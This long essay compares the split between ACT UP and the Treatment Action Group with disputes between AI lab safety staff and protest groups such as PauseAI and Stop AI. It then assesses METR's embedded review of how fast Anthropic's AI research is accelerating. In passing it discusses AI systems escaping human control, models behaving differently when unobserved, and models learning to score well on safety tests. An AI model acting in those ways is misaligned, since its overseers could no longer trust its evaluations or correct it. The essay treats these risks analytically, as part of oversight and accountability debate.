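The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a description, not what an official or a company would concede, and the effect may not last. ACT UP's protests were also milder than the violence and destruction in the studies. Still, the findings suggest that the split may have helped TAG in a way that neither Schulman nor Harrington considered. Before 1992 the same people had often done both jobs, as Staley did in the AZT price campaign. By leaving, TAG made itself easier to tell apart from ACT UP. That may have helped TAG while ACT UP remained disruptive, but less as ACT UP shrank.

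ACT UP's militancy also made the negotiators' work harder. Harrington recalled that some researchers on the ACTG committee for anti-HIV drugs still resented a 1990 campaign in which ACT UP had attacked a "Gang of Five". He found that committee much harder to influence than the one on opportunistic infections, though he also attributed this to the committee's power and the difficulty of treating HIV.

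Both studies assume that the radicals and the moderates want roughly the same thing. That was true of ACT UP and the future members of TAG in 1989, and mostly true of the two groups in 1993. But in 1994 they wanted opposite things on saquinavir, which made the militant group an opponent of the moderate one.

### Why the histories disagree

David France's documentary *How to Survive a Plague* (2012) follows Staley, Harrington and other treatment activists until successful drugs arrive in 1996. A viewer could easily see the split as a painful step on the way to victory. Schulman's *Let the Record Show* (2021) gives much more space to women, people of colour, drug users and the poor. It covers 1987 to 1993, so the split comes near the end, as ACT UP is collapsing. How the split appears in each work depends partly on where the account stops. France's film ends before it becomes clear how many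 people could not get the drugs, and Schulman's book ends before the funeral at the White House and the campaign over South Africa.

Schulman objects to stories in which "a white individual, or a handful of them" changes history. She told Pobric that in America, change comes from coalitions. *Good Activist, Bad Activist*, in the London Review of Books, also argues that the myth of the white male hero misrepresents a group with "an aversion to hierarchy". But France was right that a few people did an unusually large share of the work on drug trials, and Schulman does not deny it. She and France disagree mainly about how much of ACT UP's activity that work represented.

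Staley gave his own version in a memoir, *Never Silent* (2021). According to a review in POZ, white gay men "almost exclusively populate" the memoir, though Staley repeatedly acknowledges his privilege. The book also covers his later drug addiction, which France's film leaves out. Staley told Jeff Berry that the film continues to inspire younger people.

Schulman's book has also been criticized from the other side. Vicky Osterweil, writing in the magazine Jewish Currents, called it hagiographic and faulted it for leaving out trans people in particular. According to Jewish Currents' *What Does the Record Show?* (2021), Schulman's response to the review caused its own controversy. Roth's complaint applies to both France and Schulman, since each tells the story of New York.

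Part of the trouble is that nobody in ACT UP saw everything the group did. Schulman and Jim Hubbard, who interviewed former members for 18 years, soon realised that everyone, themselves included, had believed that ACT UP was whatever they and their friends were doing. Schulman had belonged to the group for years without knowing that its housing committee was finding homes for Haitians with HIV whom the government had detained at Guantánamo Bay.

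The interviews also began after many of the people who could have given a different account had died, including almost all of ACT UP's women with HIV. Harrington and Staley lived long enough to take the new drugs and explain why they left.

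## What do AI safety staff inside labs and protest groups accuse each other of?

A similar quarrel is now under way over artificial intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI systems, and each employs researchers to find out how those systems could be dangerous and make them safer. Groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI want the companies to halt.

Both sides fear that a company will build AI more capable than people and lose control of it, which could end in human extinction. They worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, because progress could then become too fast for anyone to check.

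Each side finds the other hard to understand because they agree about the danger. Activists cannot see why someone who thinks a company might destroy humanity would work there. Many safety researchers expect the systems will be built whether they stay or leave, and would rather have people who worry about the danger working at the labs.

### The groups outside

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international agreement to pause the most advanced AI work. It lobbies politicians and keeps its demonstrations lawful. It is short of money. A reader of its appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how PauseAI was telling volunteers that its funds would last only until October.

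Stop AI, based in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its co-founder Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025 and lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi held a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind in London. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), neither company responded.

The two men's supporters often ask for less than an immediate halt. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if every other major company agreed to do the same. DeepMind would not have to stop until its rivals made the same promise.

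In March 2026 Trazzi helped organise a demonstration called Stop the AI Race, in which protesters marched from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism quoted his claim that it was the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States.

The protests became more frequent in the autumn. On 20 October activists in 50 American cities and colleges called for a freeze on AI development. Only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). A new organisation called Irreplaceable, whose founders came from climate, civil rights and union campaigns, had organised the protests. Some signs were about data centres' water use, which has little to do with losing control of AI.

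On 19 November more than 100 people gathered at Anthropic's headquarters as the company's shares began trading. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) describes seeing police handcuff at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Police also arrested at least four people outside the Nasdaq building in New York. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the protesters there were mainly angry about the risk to pension funds and about military use of Anthropic's models.

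Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike at Anthropic. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that he wants the company to stop training AI and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. 2 December was his tenth day without food. Pho (2026) observed in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that few AI safety advocates are open to measures as drastic as their warnings seem to justify.

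These groups do not form a single movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little that unites Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction. AI's critics have not settled on a common aim, whereas climate campaigners, who also disagree about a great deal, share the aim of slowing and reversing global warming.

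### "Not a safe AI company"

They did agree in opposing Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, even as it weakens its promises. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

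More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the leaders of PauseAI, several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, quoted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

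Verdon and Meindertsma could sign the same text because it calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but does not address whether anyone should stop building AI. The long list of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond the protest groups, but much weaker evidence of support for a pause.

Some of the signers also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf and Igor Babuschkin help run other AI companies, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. These interests are a reason to check the signers' accusations, but they don't show that the accusations are false.

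The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accompanied the statement and set out its case in more detail. One charge is that Anthropic warned the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a central advantage. Anthropic's filing for the share sale did warn that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning alone is not hypocritical, since companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks. The sales pitch is harder to defend, because Anthropic says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but a company that advertises its progress towards it is helping to bring it about.

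The centre also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The company's record on legislation is mixed, though, as in 2025 it publicly endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. The remaining charge, about Anthropic's promise to pause, matters most for its staff.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy set out the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing more dangerous models, and committed it to pausing if its models became more capable before those safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

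Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, gave the company's reasons to TIME that month, saying it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. This argument is serious because if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the next dangerous system will come from somebody less careful.

But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts the company. Kaplan's argument also doesn't apply to Trazzi's request, which was for a halt that would begin only when every major company agreed. It applies better to Callender, who wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

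Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised the change for a different reason. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's safety policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could already do. Criminals have used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government. Khlaaf thinks the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety". PauseAI's members would share her criticism of the company but disagree with her about which dangers matter most.

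The episode weakened the position of Anthropic's safety staff. They could once point to a written rule that required the company to stop in certain circumstances, but the company had written the rule and was able to change it.

### The case against the staff

The November statement accused a company, but many activists also blame its safety researchers, who they say make a reckless race look respectable.

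A company with well-known safety researchers will find it easier to recruit, raise money and reassure politicians, however sincere those researchers are. One way to test whether they do more than improve the company's image is to see what they say when the company would prefer them to stay quiet.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote online that neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that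 Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

No company would choose to have its head of alignment science say this, so Hubinger was not acting as a spokesman. But his frankness does not entirely clear him of the activists' charge, because Anthropic can cite his freedom to speak as a sign of its honesty, and he still works for a company that he admits has no plan.

Activists also point to money. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, and its share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Days before the sale, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the company, said in an interview that AI would probably make almost everyone unemployable. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, argued that Lin stood to gain from frightening talk, because investors would pay more for a more powerful product.

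This is a poor explanation of Lin's warning. Telling people they will never work again also gives them a reason to demand strict regulation, which could lower the value of his shares. Coxon gave an equally frightening warning when he left.

Shares are more worrying when they give staff a reason to keep quiet. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. Anthropic had also put similar promises in some severance agreements, and backed down only after the outcry over OpenAI's.

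Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept that money can change who works at a company. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he was worried new employees were not there for its mission. Critics interviewed in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect Anthropic's share sale to test its commitment to safety.

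The activists' strongest point is that safety staff cannot stop a release. Safety staff can test a model, write a report and argue, but the company's leaders decide. If they are determined to go ahead, a safety researcher can either accept it or leave.

### The case for working inside

Anthropic gave its main defence in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. The essay argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers could make little progress on them without studying such systems.

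The argument is convincing for some kinds of research. Testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching requires access to that model, ideally including its internal workings as well as its answers. Companies rarely give outsiders that much access. But the argument is a better justification for studying powerful models than for building the next one, and Anthropic does both.

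Anthropic also says a careful company can change what the others do, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company says it had a version of Claude ready in spring 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI started a race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March.

The companies' safety policies are better evidence for the argument. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable one three months later and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic probably influenced the others, though the British government had also been asking companies for such policies. But if rivals copy Anthropic, they may also copy its decision to drop the commitments to pause.

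Some critics think the company's founders did more to start the AI race than they have since done to make it safer. Several of the founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, before leaving OpenAI. The accusation is hard to prove or disprove because nobody can say how quickly others would have built similar systems without them.

### Do protests alienate allies?

People who prefer to work inside companies often say that protesters pick the wrong targets and put off potential allies. Reichstadter's hunger strike started an argument about this on two internet forums popular with AI safety researchers. Most participants were not speaking for a company, but they included sympathisers with both camps.

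In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, on the forum LessWrong, a supporter of the strike conceded that protesting against the most reckless companies would seem more sensible. He defended choosing Anthropic because many of its employees care about safety, and a starving man at the entrance would make them talk about it. He also thought OpenAI would have removed Reichstadter sooner, since Stop AI's members had already chained themselves to its doors.

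A sceptic replied in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, also called *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, that a hunger strike can work by forcing an opponent to act or by attracting public attention. He ruled out the first and thought the second highly unlikely, because only people who already agreed would notice.

He underestimated the publicity, since several news organisations covered the strike, but he was right that it would not force Anthropic to act. The company gave Reichstadter no public answer, and five months after the strike began it weakened its promise to pause. The strike may still have affected employees privately, as its supporter hoped.

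People who fear that protest will alienate allies also assume that those allies would otherwise have stayed friendly. By November 2026 Anthropic was losing them, and hunger strikers had little to do with it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. The critics said they objected to the race to build self-improving AI and the weaker safety promises.

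Violence would be a much better reason for employees to turn against the protesters. Wired reported on 21 November 2025 that OpenAI had told staff in its San Francisco offices to stay inside that day after learning of a threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said that the man had renounced non-violence, that the group was still committed to it, and that it had warned the police and the companies. PauseAI also rejects violence and goes further by forbidding its members to break the law at its protests.

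The alarm shows a risk that any group takes when it tells frightened people that a few named companies are about to kill everyone. Safety researchers inside those companies issue much the same warning. Stop AI's members reported one of their own, so the alarm is not evidence that the group encourages violence.

### Staff who changed a decision, and staff who left

The best-known case of employees changing an AI company's decision is from 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025.

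OpenAI's staff and former staff also won a change in 2024. After Kokotajlo's refusal and press reports, the company said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it. People inside and outside the company needed each other in this case, because journalists could not have reported on the agreements unless someone had shown them.

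Safety tests have also affected how companies release their models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It still put the model on sale, with stricter safeguards than any it had used before, so the testers' work affected only the conditions of the release.

Other researchers decided they could not change their companies enough by staying. Jan Leike helped lead a team at OpenAI meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he evidently still believed in doing safety research inside an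 AI company.

Coxon's resignation is a different kind of case, because his job was to make the models more capable. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), he had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He therefore cannot tell us much about how often safety staff win arguments, though he knew a good deal about how fast the companies were moving.

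These examples probably give a distorted picture. A researcher who resigns in protest gets into the newspapers, while one who quietly persuades a manager to delay a release usually does not, and confidentiality rules may prevent anyone from discussing the delay. Safety staff may therefore have had more influence than the public record shows. Outsiders also have little way of telling a researcher who often wins such arguments from one who only believes he does.

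### Moving between the two

Some people have worked on both sides. Ten weeks after resigning, Coxon joined the crowd outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). David Krueger, an AI professor in Montréal who runs the campaign group Evitable, spoke at the protest. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the November statement. So did Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

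None of the four still worked at the big companies when they protested or signed. Nobody named on the statement's website lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a current employer. An employee who signed would be telling investors not to trust the company the day before a record share sale. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is about as far as any current employee has gone in public.

The protesters have not given up on people like him. In London, Trazzi asked DeepMind's employees, as well as its directors, to do everything in their power to stop the race.

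## How far does the AIDS case apply to AI safety?

Trazzi was campaigning on the pavement outside DeepMind and wanted its staff to help from the inside. ACT UP had people both inside and outside the institutions it was trying to change, and The Forge, a magazine for organisers, credits "an effective inside/outside strategy" with winning many of the group's demands.

AI campaigners have looked to other movements too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust an industry or let it "set the narrative". He thinks some people in AI safety still regard certain companies as the good ones. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the British campaign against the slave trade, in which members of parliament and former slaves worked alongside a growing public movement. He takes hope from how quickly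 it changed people's minds. But the campaigners took 20 years to get the trade banned and about 30 more to end slavery, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

These comparisons are mostly about winning over the public. The AIDS case is more useful for understanding what happens when an institution lets in some of its critics, though it matches the AI dispute much better in some respects than in others.

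### Aims

In 1988 ACT UP insisted that it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", according to WETA. The group wanted good drugs sooner, and drug companies wanted to sell them sooner, so a deal could benefit both.

AI companies and their critics also share a stated aim of not losing control of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But Burroughs Wellcome could cut the price of AZT and still have a profitable drug, whereas an AI company that stops building new models while its rivals carry on may soon have nothing that customers want.

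The saquinavir dispute is therefore a closer match to AI safety than the campaigns of the 1980s, because TAG wanted a product held back. But Roche still needed FDA approval. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. An employee who loses an argument inside one of these companies is therefore less able to rely on a regulator to step in.

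### Who speaks for whom

Many of TAG's founders had HIV, which gave them a personal reason to care whether a drug worked, though it did not make them representative of everyone with the disease.

An AI system that escaped human control would endanger everyone, so a safety researcher has the same to lose as anyone else, and may also have something to gain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that scientists outside the companies would also suffer from a catastrophe but stand to gain much less than employees do from faster AI development. Harrington's illness made him more demanding of drug companies, whereas shares in an AI company, if they affect a researcher at all, probably make the researcher less demanding of it.

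AI protesters have no special mandate either. When activists argued about ACTG 076, someone could at least ask pregnant women with HIV what they wanted. There is no comparable group for AI whose opinion would carry particular weight.

### Employees and visitors

TAG's members argued with Fauci but did not work for him, so they risked little more than their invitations to meetings when they took the NIH reform to Congress. TAG did come to rely on drug-company grants, but no company could fire Harrington. An Anthropic employee who lobbied Congress against the company's wishes would probably risk their job.

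Lab safety staff may more closely resemble the Burroughs Wellcome virologist who told Harrington and Staley in 1989 that the future lay in combining drugs. The advice was good and the activists used it, but the virologist still worked for the company.

### Finding out who was right

ACTG 076 began enrolling women in April 1991, and doctors had its results by February 1994. Trials did not settle every dispute, but they could prove an expert wrong, as Roche's smaller saquinavir trial did with Harrington.

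AI safety researchers seldom get such a clear answer. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the tests.

This makes the charge of co-optation harder to answer. If colleagues talk a researcher out of a good objection, the researcher may never learn that it was good. A researcher who was right to give way cannot prove it. Outsiders cannot yet judge either researcher by results, so they have to go by what each one did.

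### No Monday meeting

Before they parted, T+D and its critics had attended the same meetings and protests. AI safety advocates, by contrast, mostly played what Transformer calls an "inside game", taking jobs in companies, government and think tanks. According to *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, almost no major AI safety organisation has done any activism or coalition-building, and PauseAI was until recently the only exception its author knew of. Only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington when the author last checked.

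Most of the insiders therefore got their positions without a protest movement behind them. Staley could offer to call off a demonstration if Burroughs Wellcome cut its price, but nobody on Anthropic's staff can make such an offer about Callender's hunger strike.

The accusation of betrayal is also weaker in the AI case. Kramer blamed T+D for abandoning people who had given it much of its power. Anthropic's safety staff did not split from PauseAI and do not owe their power to it.

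### Evaluators as the closer match

Some AI companies now let outside organisations examine their models and internal records. These evaluators resemble TAG more closely than the companies' own staff do. They know the subject well enough for the companies to take them seriously, they see material the public cannot, and they do not work for the companies.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), where Cotra works, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It separated from another research group, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. METR's *Updates* record that its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about an incident involving OpenAI. Like TAG in 1993, METR can take its concerns to Congress. But METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence, whereas TAG also chained people to trucks and lobbied for particular laws.

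In the summer of 2026 Anthropic invited METR to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters a great deal to protesters, because recursive self-improvement would begin with AI speeding up AI research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, the use of AI and test scores, some of which came from unreleased models. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

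During this work, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Twice as fast, with wide margins

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one whose result a computer can grade.

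The public part of the evidence relies heavily on an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and it thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, making the later rise look steeper than it was.

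METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed among themselves about the cause, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave those answers little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

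METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. According to the assessment, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

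Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

Protesters have good reason to take that argument seriously. If the missing passages explain how to double the speed of AI research, publishing them could speed up the race that PauseAI wants to stop. But Anthropic would also have had ordinary business reasons to keep such passages from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

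TAG's readers were better able to check its claims in 1992. Gonsalves and Harrington based their report on the NIH's own grant lists and budget records, which a sceptic could in principle have requested from the same officials.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then recognise a careless evaluator, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. The November assessment fell well short of this. METR had accepted Anthropic's right to redact, probably because it would otherwise have seen much less.

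### Anthropic's own account

METR was most critical of what Anthropic had already told the public. In a risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was a speedup of just under a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

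METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial, and Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate. METR's complaint was still fair because Anthropic expressed more certainty in public than in private about a limit it might already have passed.

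METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, concluding that the company had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the sample size and the questions made the results weak evidence about the overall risk.

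### Has Anthropic co-opted METR?

METR's position partly fits Selznick's idea of formal co-optation, since METR has desks at Anthropic but no power over what the company builds. Anthropic benefits from having a respected outsider vouch for its openness. In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. These points are sound, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR was never meaningfully independent. Seven weeks after the essay appeared, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's August report.

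Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from the same research centre as some of them. Schulman made a similar point about T+D's lunches with drug executives. Such ties may make some objections awkward to raise.

METR is much less financially dependent on AI companies than TAG was on drug companies. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it. Losing its drug-company grants in 1998 might have bankrupted TAG.

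METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. Gyges considers these equivalent to cash. Gyges also traces one grant through another organisation to investors in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR.

METR probably depends on AI companies more for access than for tokens, because it could buy tokens with its donors' money but could not buy a company's internal data. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. Without permission, METR can test the models a company has released, but not those it uses only internally.

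Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not own the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares, but it is harder to call people operationally independent when they use the company's computers in its offices.

TAG's best answer to the charge of capture was that it had taken positions that cost drug companies money. METR's main finding does not count as such a position, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and investors may well have liked to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's criticism of the August risk report is better evidence of independence. METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to go public, so the same investors could read that the company had understated something important.

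Even this evidence is inconclusive. If Holdo and Bengtsson are right that institutions gain from critics who look independent, a company may accept some criticism because it makes an evaluator's approval more valuable. METR also did not have to take a position as difficult as TAG's on saquinavir. It thought the risk from the July models was low, so it had no reason to ask Anthropic to hold them back.

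Anthropic has clearly accepted METR by Gamson's test. Whether anyone has gained depends on whom METR acts for. The public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic, so METR has at least partly achieved its aim. People who want a pause have not got one, though they have gained an argument for it.

### Questions to ask an insider

*Who can remove the insiders?* ACT UP's members could at least try to order the Treatment and Data Committee to stop meeting Fauci. In AI, insiders can be removed mainly by the company under examination, which can dismiss an employee or withdraw an evaluator's access. The public and the protest groups can't do either.

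Staff at AI labs get salaries, and often shares, from the company they are supposed to restrain. METR publishes a list of its main donors, so the public can learn more about its funding than Kurth's readers learned about the companies funding TAG.

*What have they opposed, and what did the company lose as a result?* METR's published reviews partly answer this. Much less is known about lab staff, because the public mostly hears from those who resign. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is a rare exception, but it does not show whether he has ever persuaded Anthropic to delay a model.

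TAG, METR and employees of AI companies have different options if they lose an argument. TAG could appeal to Congress and, over saquinavir, to the FDA, which could refuse to license the drug. METR has testified to the Senate and can publish its conclusions, though not always the evidence for them. An employee can complain to a manager, go public or leave.

AIDS activists could eventually tell whether they had been right in several of their disputes, sometimes to their embarrassment. AI safety researchers and their critics would have to agree on what to measure before they could settle their disputes the same way.
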